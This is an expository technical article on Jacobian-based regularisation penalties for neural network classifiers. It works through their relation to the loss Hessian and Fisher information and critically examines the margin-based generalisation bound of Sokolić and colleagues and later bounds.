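# Jacobian regularisation of neural networks and the trace of the Jacobian-Hessian product

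## The Jacobian, the loss Hessian and the penalties built from them

Jacobian regularisation trains a neural network so that small changes in its input cause only small changes in its output. It adds a penalty to the training loss, which measures how badly the network does on its training examples. The penalty grows with the sensitivity of the outputs to the inputs. Researchers have tried versions of the idea since the early 1990s, partly for robustness (a slightly noisy picture should get the same label as the clean one) and partly to shrink the generalisation gap, the difference between a model's error on its training data and its expected error on new data. A related penalty weights the sensitivity by the curvature of the loss. It appears in a second-order approximation of how random noise or dropout (switching off random units during training) changes the loss.

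### From an input to a loss

A classifier takes an input x, for instance the d pixel values of an image, and computes one raw score for each of K classes. These scores f(x) are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

p_k = exp(f_k) / Σ_j exp(f_j)

Adding the same constant to every logit leaves p unchanged, so p depends only on the differences between logits. The cross-entropy loss is ℓ = −log p_y, where p_y is the probability the model gives to the correct class y. The loss is about 0.11 when p_y = 0.9 and 2.30 when p_y = 0.1.

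The penalties need two derivatives of this loss with respect to the logits. The gradient is g = p − e_y, where e_y is the one-hot label, a vector with a 1 in the place of the correct class and 0 elsewhere. Differentiating again gives the loss Hessian:

H = diag(p) − ppᵀ

The diagonal entries of H are p_k(1 − p_k) and its off-diagonal entries are −p_j p_k. H does not depend on the label, because e_y is a constant. H is also the derivative of the softmax function, ∂p/∂f. *Why Adversarial Training of ReLU Networks Is Difficult?* (2022) uses this identity in proving that H is positive semidefinite (vᵀHv is never negative). This also follows from the fact that vᵀHv is the variance of v_k when class k is drawn with probability p_k. The variance is zero if all the v_k are equal, and it is close to zero for any fixed v if p puts nearly all its weight on one class. These two facts explain most of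 the differences between the penalties below.

### The Jacobian and its size

The input-output Jacobian J is the K × d matrix of derivatives ∂f_k/∂x_i, with one row per class. J without a qualifier always refers to the logits. The corresponding matrix for the probabilities, the softmax Jacobian, equals HJ by the chain rule.

Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, motivate a penalty on J with a first-order expansion. For a perturbation δ of the input,

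f(x + δ) = f(x) + Jδ + terms of order ‖δ‖²

so for small enough δ the logits shift by roughly Jδ. If all the entries of J are small, the shift is small in every direction.

Two norms are commonly used to measure the size of J. The spectral norm ‖J‖₂ is the largest factor by which J can stretch a vector, so even in the worst direction the logits move by at most ‖J‖₂‖δ‖ to first order. The Frobenius norm ‖J‖_F is the square root of the sum of squared entries. It describes a typical direction, since the expected squared shift is ‖J‖_F²‖δ‖²/d for a δ of fixed length pointing in a uniformly random direction. The Frobenius norm is at least as large as the spectral norm and at most √K times as large.

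Jacobian regularisation adds a multiple of ‖J‖_F², averaged over the training examples, to the loss. The Frobenius norm is popular mostly for convenience, since its square is the trace tr(JᵀJ). Varga, Csiszárik and Zombori (2017), in *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models*, treat it as a proxy for the spectral norm, which they regard as infeasible to compute directly for a vector of outputs. The two norms are within a constant factor of each other, but Varga et al. warn that the same is true of L1 and L2 penalties on weights, and optimising those can lead to very different behaviour. For a linear model f(x) = Wx + b, the Jacobian is W and the penalty reduces to ordinary weight decay (a penalty on the squared weights), but in a deep network the two penalties differ.

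The expansion is local, and the penalty applies only at the training points. In principle, a function could be flat in a tiny neighbourhood of each training point and steep everywhere in between, and the penalty would still be close to zero. Varga and colleagues raise this objection. The penalty does not rule out such functions, but stochastic gradient descent found solutions that generalise instead in their experiments on the real and synthetic tasks they tested.

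### Four penalties on the same Jacobian

One can ask for stable logits, stable probabilities or a stable loss, and the choice changes the penalty.

- **tr(JᵀJ)** is the squared Frobenius norm of J. It measures how far the logits move.
- **tr(JᵀHJ)** is the Jacobian-Hessian trace. It measures how far the predicted distribution moves, in the sense of information theory.
- **tr(JᵀH²J)** is the squared Frobenius norm of the softmax Jacobian HJ. It measures how far the probabilities move in ordinary Euclidean distance.
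- **‖Jᵀg‖²** is the input-gradient penalty. By the chain rule Jᵀg is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, so this penalty measures how fast the loss itself changes.

The information-theoretic reading of the Jacobian-Hessian trace comes from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information*, show that the divergence between the predictions at x and at x + δ is approximately ½ δᵀJᵀHJδ. The matrix JᵀHJ is the Fisher information of the predicted label with respect to the input, and its trace adds up the sensitivity over all input directions. (Sokolić and colleagues, in *Robust Large Margin Deep Neural Networks* (2016), make a similar link in a one-dimensional case, where a small Jacobian implies small Fisher information about the size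 of a perturbation.)

The input-gradient penalty looks like the odd one out, since it alone depends on the label. It is in fact closely tied to the Jacobian-Hessian trace. Suppose one draws the label y at random from the model's own probabilities p instead of taking it from the data. The average of e_y is then p, so g = p − e_y has mean zero, and its covariance is

Σ_y p_y (p − e_y)(p − e_y)ᵀ = diag(p) − ppᵀ = H

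Since ‖Jᵀg‖² = tr(JᵀggᵀJ), its average over such labels equals tr(JᵀHJ). Zhang and colleagues carry out this calculation entry by entry in their appendix. Under cross-entropy, H is therefore both the curvature of the loss and the covariance of its gradient.

For example, suppose there are two inputs and two classes, with J = diag(2, 1) and p = (0.9, 0.1). The first input affects only the first logit, at rate 2, and the second input affects only the second logit, at rate 1. H has 0.09 in each diagonal entry and −0.09 in each off-diagonal entry.

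- tr(JᵀJ) = 4 + 1 = 5.
- tr(JᵀHJ) = 4 × 0.09 + 1 × 0.09 = 0.45.
- H² has 0.0162 on its diagonal, so tr(JᵀH²J) = 5 × 0.0162 = 0.081.
- If class 1 is correct, g = (−0.1, 0.1) and Jᵀg = (−0.2, 0.1), with squared length 0.05. If class 2 is correct, g = (0.9, −0.9) and Jᵀg = (1.8, −0.9), with squared length 4.05.

Weighting the last two values by p gives 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 4.05 = 0.45, which matches the Jacobian-Hessian trace. The table repeats the calculation with the same J for an undecided model and a very confident one.

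| Penalty | p = (0.5, 0.5) | p = (0.9, 0.1) | p = (0.999, 0.001) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| tr(JᵀJ) | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| tr(JᵀHJ) | 1.25 | 0.45 | 0.0050 |
| tr(JᵀH²J) | 0.625 | 0.081 | 0.000010 |
| ‖Jᵀg‖², class 1 correct | 1.25 | 0.05 | 0.000005 |
| ‖Jᵀg‖², class 2 correct | 1.25 | 4.05 | 4.99 |

tr(JᵀJ) does not depend on p at all. The Jacobian-Hessian trace and the squared softmax Jacobian fade as the model becomes confident, and they fade at different speeds: if q is the probability of the less likely class, the trace shrinks in proportion to q and the squared softmax Jacobian in proportion to q². The input-gradient penalty also shrinks like q² when the model is confident and right. When the model is confident and wrong, the penalty stays near its maximum. On a mislabelled training image, then, the input-gradient penalty can be large while the Jacobian-Hessian trace is almost zero, even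 though the two agree on average over the model's own labels.

A small J makes all four penalties small. No eigenvalue of H exceeds 2 max_k p_k(1 − p_k), and Zhang and colleagues use this to bound the spectral norm of JᵀHJ by that quantity times ‖J‖₂². The theorem in their main text omits the factor 2, but their appendix includes it. The factor is necessary because, with two equally likely classes and J equal to the identity, the spectral norm is 0.5 and the bound without the factor would be 0.25. Since p_k(1 − p_k) is at most ¼, the eigenvalues of H never exceed ½, so tr(JᵀHJ) ≤ ½ tr(JᵀJ) and tr(JᵀH²J) ≤ ½ tr(JᵀHJ).

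The converse fails, and this matters for training. Suppose the model with p = (0.9, 0.1) triples all its logits. The Jacobian triples too, so tr(JᵀJ) rises from 5 to 45. The probability of the second class drops from 0.1 to about 0.0014, and the Jacobian-Hessian trace falls from 0.45 to about 0.06. No prediction changes, because the boundary between the classes lies where the two logits are equal, and tripling both does not move it. The classification margin, which is the distance from the example to the nearest point that the model classifies differently, is also unchanged. Zhang and colleagues interpret a small Fisher matrix at a confident prediction as a sign of a stable and robust region. This is right for infinitesimal perturbations but needs more support for perturbations of a fixed size, since the model in the example lowered its trace merely by becoming more confident. On its own,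 tr(JᵀJ) is no better as a measure of margin, since it rose ninefold while the boundary stayed the same. Sokolić and colleagues' margin bound uses the gap between the logits relative to the size of J.

The penalties also differ in how they treat changes common to all logits. If both rows of J are (3, 0), increasing the first input raises both logits equally and leaves the probabilities unchanged. Here tr(JᵀJ) is 18 and the other three penalties are zero. So some of the logit changes that tr(JᵀJ) suppresses may not affect the prediction.

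Which weighting works better is an empirical question. Varga and colleagues prefer the logits because the softmax flattens out at confident predictions, so a penalty on its output gives the weights little gradient. They report that logits worked better on their tasks. Wei, Kakade and Ma (2020), in *The Implicit and Explicit Regularization Effects of Dropout*, instead see the weighting by H as an important part of why dropout works, because it emphasises classes whose predicted probability is neither negligible nor close to 1.

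The penalties also differ in how much computation they need. Etmann (2019), in *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation*, counts how often training must apply a layer's linear map or a transposed version of it. For a network of L layers, ordinary training takes 2L − 1 such operations per example, and training with the input-gradient penalty takes 4L − 1. The exact squared Frobenius norm needs a separate pass for each of the K classes, which brings the total to 2L − 1 + K(3L − 1) without shortcuts. With 20 layers and 10 classes, the three totals are 39, 79 and 629. Etmann also gives a reordering for piecewise-linear networks that reduces the Frobenius penalty's computation by almost a third. By the identity above, the squared length of one input gradient, computed with a label drawn from p, is an unbiased estimate of the Jacobian-Hessian trace and takes little computation. Estimating the trace's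 gradient with respect to the weights takes more care, because the weights also affect the distribution from which the label is drawn.

### The curvature of the loss in input space

JᵀHJ is also a piece of a more familiar object, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the input. The first derivative is Jᵀg. Differentiating this product once more gives one term from the change in g, which is HJ, and another from the change in J:

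∇²ₓℓ = JᵀHJ + Σ_k g_k ∇²ₓf_k

JᵀHJ is the curvature that the loss contributes when one treats the network as linear around x. The sum contains the network's own curvature, weighted by the errors g_k. It depends on the label and can have either sign. If one again averages over labels from p, the sum is zero because g then has mean zero. It is also small wherever the model fits the label closely. Wei and colleagues make the same split at a network's hidden layers and drop the network-curvature term, partly because a term that can be negative makes a poor regulariser.

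The sum is zero almost everywhere for ReLU networks, whose units compute max(0, z). A ReLU network is piecewise linear: it divides the input space into regions, and inside each region every logit is a linear function of x plus a constant, so its second derivatives are zero. The exceptions are the boundaries between regions, which have measure zero (a randomly chosen input lands on one with probability zero). *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* (Singla, Wallace and colleagues, 2019) uses the zero second derivatives to write the input Hessian of such a network in closed form, as exactly JᵀHJ, and to show that it is positive semidefinite.

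A Hessian that is positive semidefinite almost everywhere does not imply that the loss is convex in the input, as Yao and colleagues point out in *Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries* (2018). For example, a ReLU network can compute the non-convex function −|x| as −max(0, x) − max(0, −x). The function's second derivative is zero everywhere except at x = 0, where the slope changes from 1 to −1. A perturbation large enough to cross several region boundaries can therefore be affected by curvature that JᵀHJ at the starting point does not include.

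Singla and colleagues also prove that, with many classes and a top probability close to one, the input Hessian is approximately of rank one and its leading eigenvector is nearly parallel to the gradient of the loss. The trace can still add information that the gradient lacks, because their approximation compares squared eigenvalues, while a trace sums the eigenvalues themselves. If each wrong class has the same tiny probability ε, H has one eigenvalue close to Kε and K − 2 eigenvalues equal to ε. For large K, these small eigenvalues add up to nearly as much as the large one, although the sum of their squares is negligible compared with its square.

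Because the network is piecewise linear, J does not depend within a region on the biases, the constants that each unit adds to its input, so the gradient of tr(JᵀJ) with respect to the biases is zero. Penalties that contain p can have a nonzero gradient there, since the biases affect p. All of these penalties can jump when a change in the weights switches a unit on or off at a training point. Varga and colleagues saw no optimisation trouble that they could attribute to the jumps. Etmann argues that averaging over a batch of examples smooths them out, and illustrates this with a toy network fitted to a sine curve.

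### Double backpropagation and contractive auto-encoders

The input-gradient penalty is the oldest of the four in this literature. In *Improving generalization performance in character recognition*, Drucker and Le Cun (1991) added a term that depends on the Jacobian to the usual training objective, to limit how much the output changes when the input changes slightly. They called the method double backpropagation. Backpropagation computes gradients by working backwards through the layers. Here one pass computes the gradient with respect to the input, and the optimiser then has to differentiate through that pass as well. They reported that the method improved generalisation in character recognition, and a journal article followed in 1992. Hoffman and colleagues know of no earlier attempt to penalise large input derivatives.

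According to Varga and colleagues, Drucker and Le Cun were limited to networks with two hidden layers in their early work because hardware was slow and they lacked tools for symbolic differentiation. Others, including Varga and colleagues by their own account, later rediscovered the idea several times, often without citing one another.

Rifai, Vincent and colleagues (2011), in *Contractive Auto-Encoders*, moved the penalty to a setting without labels. An auto-encoder is a network that compresses or recodes its input into a hidden representation h (the encoder) and then reconstructs the input from h (the decoder). Their penalty is the squared Frobenius norm of the encoder's Jacobian, ∂h/∂x. On its own this would drive the encoder towards a constant, which is perfectly stable and useless. The reconstruction loss prevents that, so the encoder has to stay sensitive to the variations that occur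 in the data and can become insensitive to the rest. With sigmoid units, which squash their input into the range from 0 to 1, the penalty has a simple form:

‖∂h/∂x‖_F² = Σ_i (h_i(1 − h_i))² Σ_j W_ij²

The penalty takes about as much computation as the reconstruction error. Rifai and colleagues used the trained encoder to initialise a classifier with one hidden layer of 1,000 units, which they then trained on labels. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, its test error was 1.14%, against 1.78% when they started from a plain auto-encoder and 1.68% from one with weight decay. Across the six pre-training methods they compared, a smaller Jacobian norm mostly went with a lower test error. One exception was the auto-encoder with weight decay, which had a smaller norm than one trained on randomly masked inputs but a higher error (1.68% against 1.57%).

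The factor h_i(1 − h_i) in the formula resembles the p_k(1 − p_k) on the diagonal of H, and both shrink as h_i or p_k approaches 0 or 1. An encoder can therefore lower its penalty either by keeping its weights small or by pushing its units towards 0 or 1, where the sigmoid is flat. In the contractive auto-encoder, an average of 86% of units were below 0.05 or above 0.95, compared with 50% in the plain auto-encoder. An auto-encoder trained to remove Gaussian noise from its inputs had a Jacobian norm almost as small as the contractive auto-encoder's, and a test error of 1.18%, with only 18% of its units in those ranges.

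## A margin argument for penalising the Jacobian: Sokolić and colleagues, 2017

Rifai and colleagues reported good experimental results but did not bound their classifiers' error on new data. Jure Sokolić, Raja Giryes, Guillermo Sapiro and Miguel Rodrigues derived such a bound in *Robust Large Margin Deep Neural Networks*, posted in 2016 and published in a journal the next year. They argue that a classifier's generalisation gap is small if all its training examples are far from its decision boundary, and that the boundary cannot be close to a training example if the Jacobian is small around that example.

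### From a margin to a bound on the gap

The claim about margins rests on a general theorem. Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Robustness and Generalization*, divide the space of all possible labelled examples into N cells, chosen without looking at the training data. They call a learning algorithm (N, ε)-robust if the model's loss on a training example differs by at most ε from its loss on any other possible example in the same cell. Suppose the loss never exceeds M. Then, with probability at least 1 − η over the draw of n independent training examples,

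generalisation gap ≤ ε + M √((2N ln 2 + 2 ln(1/η)) / n)

The proof splits the gap into two parts. The first is the difference between the expected loss and the training loss within a cell that contains training examples, which is at most ε by definition. The second arises because the training examples are a random sample, so a cell that holds 1% of the probability may receive 2% of the examples, or none. By a standard inequality for such counts, these discrepancies, added up over all cells, exceed λ with probability at most 2^N exp(−nλ²/2). Setting this probability equal to η and solving for λ gives the square root. The definition does not restrict the model in cells without training examples, so the loss there can be as high as M, and the square root also accounts for this.

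If the model has a margin on the training set, ε is zero. Suppose the model classifies every training example correctly and gives the same label to every point within distance γ of it. We divide the input space into pieces of diameter at most γ, then split each piece by label to form cells. A new example in the same cell as a training example has the same label and lies within γ of it, so the model classifies it correctly too. With a loss of 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, M is 1 and the loss on both examples is 0. Since the training error is 0, the gap equals the test error.

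It remains to count the cells. The covering number of a set at radius ρ is the smallest number of balls of radius ρ that cover it. Balls of radius γ/2 have diameter γ, so N is the number of classes K times the covering number at γ/2. Covering the whole of pixel space would take an absurd number of balls, so Sokolić and colleagues assume that the inputs lie on a smooth k-dimensional surface (a manifold) inside it. Such a surface needs at most (C/ρ)^k balls, where the constant C reflects its size and shape. The bound becomes

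generalisation gap ≤ √(2 ln 2 · K · (2C/γ)^k / n) + √(2 ln(1/η) / n)

The theorem needs N in advance, but N depends on the margin, which is known only after training. Xu and Mannor deal with this by making the bound hold for all N at once, which replaces ln(1/η) with ln(N(N + 1)/η). Sokolić and colleagues leave out this correction, which would add only about 0.3% to the quantity under the square root in the example below.

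### What the bound gives in numbers

With 10 classes, a 10-dimensional manifold, C = 1 and a margin of γ = 1, there are 10 × 2¹⁰ = 10,240 cells, and the first term of the bound falls below 1 only above about 14,200 training examples. With fewer examples the bound is vacuous, because an error rate is never above 1. Halving the margin to 0.5 multiplies the number of examples required by 2¹⁰, to about 14.5 million. A 20-dimensional manifold with a margin of 1 requires the same number. Reducing the first term to 0.1 takes a hundred times as many examples. For comparison, CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 50,000 training images.

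The case γ = 1 is impossible here. The balls of radius γ around two training examples of different classes cannot overlap, because the model gives the two balls different labels, so the examples are at least 2γ apart. With C = 1, a single ball of radius 1 contains all the data, and ten points in such a ball cannot all be more than 1.49 apart. The margin is therefore at most about 0.745, and at that value the threshold is roughly 268,000 examples. The margin is smaller still on real data, because one pair of near-identical images with different labels forces γ close to zero for the entire training set.

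This weakness was known before Sokolić and colleagues used the theorem. *Supervised Metric Learning with Generalization Guarantees* (2013) notes that robustness bounds are generally loose because the covering numbers can be large. The bound still implies that a larger margin is better for fixed data, and its formula does not include the network's depth or width.

### From the Jacobian to a margin

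To get a lower bound on the margin, Sokolić and colleagues integrate the Jacobian along the line from x to another point x′:

f(x′) − f(x) = [∫₀¹ J(x + t(x′ − x)) dt] (x′ − x)

This holds exactly at any distance, unlike the first-order expansion. The output therefore moves by at most ‖x′ − x‖ times the largest spectral norm of J on the line.

Now let x be a correctly classified training example with label y, and let x\* be the nearest point where some other class j ties with y. The distance between them is the margin γ(x). At x the output for y is ahead of the output for j, and at x\* the lead is gone. With e_y and e_j as one-hot vectors,

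f_y(x) − f_j(x) = (e_y − e_j)ᵀ(f(x) − f(x\*)) ≤ √2 · sup ‖J‖₂ · γ(x)

The √2 is the length of e_y − e_j, and the supremum (the largest value) runs over all points within γ(x) of x. Define the score o(x) as the lead of the correct output over the next highest one, divided by √2. Then

γ(x) ≥ o(x) / sup ‖J‖₂

A network can thus only have a boundary near x if its lead at x is small or its Jacobian is large somewhere nearby.

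The unknown margin appears on both sides, since it also sets the size of the neighbourhood, but the bound is still usable. For any radius r, if o(x) is at least r times the largest spectral norm within r of x, the margin is at least r.

The paper's score multiplies the lead by √2 instead of dividing by it, because the proof treats √2(e_y − e_j) as a vector of length 1 when its length is 2. The printed inequality therefore gives twice the margin that the argument supports. With a 10-dimensional manifold, this factor of 2 changes the required number of examples by a factor of 1,024.

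The other slip is in the constraint on the Jacobian. To guarantee a margin of γ, one needs o/sup ‖J‖₂ > γ, and therefore

sup ‖J‖₂ < o/γ

The paper prints γ·o on the right-hand side. That cannot be correct, since it would allow a larger Jacobian when the required margin is larger. With o = 0.7 and γ = 0.5, the Jacobian has to stay below 1.4, while the printed version gives 0.35. The two bounds agree only at γ = 1. Neither error affects the qualitative conclusion that, at the same score, a smaller Jacobian guarantees a larger margin.

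Sokolić and colleagues then loosen the inequality in stages. They replace the supremum near x with a supremum over the convex hull of all inputs, then with the product of the spectral norms of the weight matrices, and finally with the product of their Frobenius norms, which weight decay keeps down. The last stage can loosen the inequality much further. For four square layers of width 784 with orthonormal rows, the product of the spectral norms is 1 and the product of the Frobenius norms is about 615,000.

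This is their case for penalising J instead of the weights. It is especially strong for networks with weight normalisation, which rescales every row of a weight matrix to length 1. The Frobenius norms of the weight matrices then depend only on the layer sizes, so they cannot explain why one network generalises better than another of the same shape. Sokolić and colleagues show that batch normalisation, which standardises each unit's output over the training examples, has a similar effect on all but the last layer of a ReLU network.

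Sokolić and colleagues also contrast their result with an earlier bound that grows like 2^(L−1) with the number of layers L, even when the product of the Frobenius norms stays the same. The comparison is fair for depth, but their own bound grows exponentially with the dimension of the data instead.

### From the theorem to a penalty

The theorem requires the Jacobian's spectral norm to be small everywhere near every training example. The penalty is the average of ‖J(x_i)‖_F² over the training examples. It therefore uses a different norm, evaluates the Jacobian only at the examples, and averages over them instead of bounding each one. These changes are not equally safe.

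Sokolić and colleagues replace the spectral norm with the Frobenius norm because the gradient of the spectral norm requires a singular value decomposition for every example. This is the safest step in their argument, since reducing the Frobenius norm also limits the spectral norm. At worst, the penalty suppresses more of the Jacobian than it has to.

Replacing the neighbourhood with its centre is much riskier, especially because Sokolić and colleagues include the final softmax in f. Their Jacobian is therefore that of the softmax output, and their penalty is tr(JᵀH²J) in the notation used above, although they point out that the theory also works for a linear last layer. Suppose there is one input x, two logits 5x and −5x, and a training example at x = 1. The boundary is at 0, so the true margin is 1. On the logits, the score is 10/√2 and the Jacobian has norm 5√2 everywhere, so the inequality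 gives exactly 1. On the probabilities, the score is about 0.71. The norm of the softmax Jacobian is largest at the boundary, where it is 3.5, so the inequality gives 0.2, which is loose but valid. At the training example, the softmax is almost flat and the norm is about 0.0006. Using that norm instead of the supremum gives an estimated margin of about 1,100.

In an experiment that bears on the same step, Sokolić and colleagues trained weight-normalised networks with two to five layers and various widths on 5,000 MNIST digits, with no other regularisation. Training accuracy was 100% in every configuration but one (99.6%), and the deeper and wider networks did better on the test set. The largest spectral norm of the Jacobian on the training set fell with depth and width, as the theory would suggest, but on the test set it rose with depth.

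Sokolić and colleagues treat the training values as an approximation to the supremum over the neighbourhoods and conclude that the theory explains the result. This seems too generous to the theory. The robustness bound is only useful if most new examples land close to a training example, and the supremum then has to cover the Jacobian at those new examples too. The largest test values may have come from a few outlying images that no neighbourhood contains. If they did not, the supremum was rising while generalisation improved.

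Averaging the penalty over examples creates a further mismatch with the theorem. The theorem uses the smallest margin in the training set, so one bad example is enough to make its bound weak, but the average penalty can be small even if a few examples have a very large Jacobian.

For large networks the authors simplify once more. The per-layer version takes the input of a layer as given, picks one output at random for each training example, and penalises the squared gradient of that output with respect to the layer's input. This needs only one extra gradient per example. The random choice is harmless on average: its expected value is the full squared Frobenius norm of the Jacobian from that layer to the output, divided by the number of outputs. But only the first layer's term is about sensitivity to the actual input, and the terms for later layers concern sensitivity to hidden values. (Hoffman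 and colleagues later kept the input-output Jacobian and made it affordable with random projections.)

In short, the theorem motivates the penalty but does not certify a network trained with it.

### The experiments

Sokolić and colleagues first compared the full penalty with weight decay on fully connected networks of two to four layers, choosing the strength of each regulariser on a separate validation set and averaging over five runs. The Jacobian penalty did better than weight decay in every configuration on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. On MNIST, a four-layer network trained with the penalty on 20,000 examples did about as well as one trained with weight decay on 50,000.

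They then moved to convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, and to residual networks (ResNets), in which each block adds its output to its input. One of the datasets, LaRED, contains depth images of ten people making 81 hand gestures. Sokolić and colleagues trained the networks on images of six of the people and tested them both on new images of those six and on images of the other four. The table gives some of the test accuracies.

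| Data and network | Training examples | Baseline | With Jacobian penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, convolutional | 1,000 | 94.00% | 96.03% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 50,000 | 99.10% | 99.35% |
| LaRED, same people | 2,000 | 61.40% | 63.56% |
| LaRED, same people | 50,000 | 97.18% | 97.54% |
| LaRED, new people | 50,000 | 45.12% | 46.78% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional with batch normalisation | 2,500 | 60.86% | 66.15% |
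| CIFAR-10, convolutional with batch normalisation | 50,000 | 87.44% | 88.95% |
| CIFAR-10, 22-layer wide ResNet | 2,500 | 55.69% | 62.79% |
| CIFAR-10, 22-layer wide ResNet | 10,000 | 71.79% | 78.70% |
| CIFAR-10, 22-layer wide ResNet, augmented | 50,000 | 93.34% | 94.32% |

The baseline is weight decay in the MNIST and LaRED rows, and the same network without the Jacobian penalty in the CIFAR-10 rows. The ResNets used the per-layer version of the penalty. "Augmented" means the network was also trained on randomly altered copies of the training images.

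The penalty improved accuracy in every comparison. The authors conclude that it helps most when data are scarce, which is true if the gain is measured in percentage points. The pattern is less clear when the gain is measured as a share of the baseline's errors. For the ResNet, the penalty removed about 16% of the errors with 2,500 examples, 24% with 10,000 and 15% with the full augmented set. The gain on LaRED's unseen people was small, and accuracy stayed below 47%, so the penalty did little to help the network handle a real change in the kind of input. These results are from 2016 and were compared with the baselines of that time.

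Sokolić and colleagues trained an 18-layer ResNet on ImageNet, a set of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They shrank the images to 128 × 128 pixels and again used the per-layer penalty.

| ImageNet set-up | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No augmentation | 89.82% | 28.29% | 61.53 |
| No augmentation, with penalty | 59.52% | 35.69% | 23.83 |
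| Augmentation | 59.89% | 46.75% | 13.14 |
| Augmentation, with penalty | 59.54% | 47.51% | 12.03 |

Without augmentation, the gap between training and test accuracy shrank by 37.7 points. Higher test accuracy accounted for 7.4 of these points, which is a real improvement. The other 30.3 (about 80%) came from lower training accuracy, which any strong regulariser can produce.

The margin theorem does not cover this network either, because it requires the model to classify every training example correctly and by a margin, and the penalised network misclassifies 40% of them. Xu and Mannor have a relaxed version that requires robustness on only part of the training set, but Sokolić and colleagues do not use it.

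Augmentation lowered the training accuracy to nearly the same level as the penalty did, but the augmented network scored 11 points higher on the test set. Adding the penalty to augmentation gained 0.76 points. The paper doesn't report the spread between runs, so it is hard to tell how meaningful that gain is.

Training with the full penalty took ten times as long per batch for the small MNIST network (0.030 seconds against 0.003). The per-layer version took 1.58 times as long on ImageNet.

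### Repairing the robustness bound

Later work has tried to fix several parts of the theory. Kawaguchi and colleagues, in *Robustness Implies Generalization via Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds* (2022), kept the cells but replaced their total number, N, with the number that contain training examples, so the bound depends on N only logarithmically. In their simulations, the new bound was exponentially better than Xu and Mannor's.

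In the example with a margin of 0.5, CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images would still have to fall into fewer than about 270 of the roughly 10.5 million cells for the bound to drop below 1 with 95% confidence. Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, list robustness among the approaches that typically give vacuous guarantees for modern networks.

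Than, Phan and Vu (2024), in *Gentle Local Robustness implies Generalization*, attribute much of the problem to ε, which is set by the worst cell. If the model makes one wrong prediction in a cell where it also classifies a training example correctly, then ε = 1 and the bound is useless. They prove that this happens even to the best possible classifier when the classes overlap. They instead weight each cell's own ε by the cell's share of the training data, so that a bad cell raises the bound only in proportion to that share.

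Two of their bounds are often below 1 for networks trained on ImageNet, but the calculation used the 50,000 validation images. Counting errors on 50,000 held-out images already gives the true error rate to within about 0.6 percentage points. The bounds may help show where a model is fragile, but they are a roundabout way to estimate its error rate.

Than and Phan present a bound that can be computed from the training set alone, and its value is 0.3 for a large image model whose validation error is 0.2. The theorem cannot be right as stated. Apart from the training error, its terms depend only on constants and the number of training examples in each cell, and the model may depend on the training data in any way. A program that memorises the training images and answers wrongly on everything else would therefore get the same bound as a network that also makes no training errors but generalises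 well. So the value of 0.3 is not good evidence that a valid bound of this kind has become informative.

### Bounds without a covering of the input space

The other line of work gives up the cells and measures the margin at the output. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, proved that for every threshold Δ > 0, with high probability,

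test error ≤ (share of training examples with a lead of at most Δ) + Õ(‖X‖R/(Δn) + √(ln(1/η)/n))

Here ‖X‖² is the sum of the squared lengths of the training inputs, R is the product of the layers' spectral norms times a correction factor, and Õ hides constants and logarithms. This bound doesn't depend on the dimension of the data manifold, and a few examples with a small lead no longer make it loose. But it does depend on the product of spectral norms, which Sokolić and colleagues had wanted to avoid because it can be far larger than the norm of the Jacobian at any real input.

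Dividing by Δ matters because a network can increase its lead just by scaling up its weights, as *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) also stresses. Bartlett and colleagues observed this in AlexNet, an early convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10. The product of norms kept growing after the difference between test and training error had levelled off, and dividing it by the margin removed the growth. They used the bound to compare distributions of normalised margins, not to estimate an error rate. These distributions were clearly worse for random labels than for true ones, and weight decay had no visible effect on them.

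Wei and Ma (2019), in *Data-dependent Sample Complexity of Deep Neural Networks via Lipschitz Augmentation*, returned to bounds based on the Jacobian. Their bound uses the norms of the hidden layers and of the Jacobians between layers, measured only on the training data, and grows polynomially with depth when these norms are small. The difficulty, which Sokolić and colleagues did not address, is that these norms can be small at the training points and large elsewhere.

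Wei and Ma get around it by defining a modified loss that rises to its maximum wherever a Jacobian or hidden layer exceeds a chosen limit. Nothing exceeds the limits on the training data, so the training loss stays the same. Everywhere else the modified loss is at least as large as the original, so a bound on it is also a bound on the original. Where the limits are exceeded, the modified loss is already at its maximum, so it cannot vary quickly. The proof needs smooth activation functions, so it does not directly cover ReLU networks.

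They also tried a theory-based penalty on the Jacobian of the lead with respect to hidden layers. On CIFAR-10 without augmentation, it reduced the test error of a 16-layer wide ResNet from 10.44% to 8.25%. With a low learning rate, it reduced the error from 5.98% to 5.46%. Both settings normally hurt generalisation. Neither penalised network matched the 4.43% error of the standard recipe, and they give no result for that recipe with the penalty.

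In a follow-up the same year, Wei and Ma (2019), in *Improved Sample Complexities for Deep Networks and Robust Classification*, found a neater route. They define the all-layer margin m(x) as the size of the smallest set of simultaneous disturbances, one at each layer and scaled to that layer's input, that makes the network misclassify x. For networks with no training errors, up to constants and logarithms,

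test error ≲ (Σ_i C_i / √n) · √(average of 1/m(x)² over the training set)

where C_i measures the complexity of layer i. The complexities add up instead of multiplying. This works because replacing one layer with a slightly different one is itself a disturbance at that layer, so it cannot change m by more than the difference between the two.

The all-layer margin is hard to compute, so Wei and Ma bound it from below. To first order, it is at least the lead at x divided by a combination of Jacobian and hidden-layer norms at x, which closely resembles the inequality of Sokolić and colleagues with the supremum dropped. Wei and Ma say openly that this step is not rigorous. They repair it with a second term that controls how fast the Jacobians can change around x, and a penalty on the Jacobian at the training points alone leaves that term out. (The same method gives a bound on the error under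 adversarial perturbations.)

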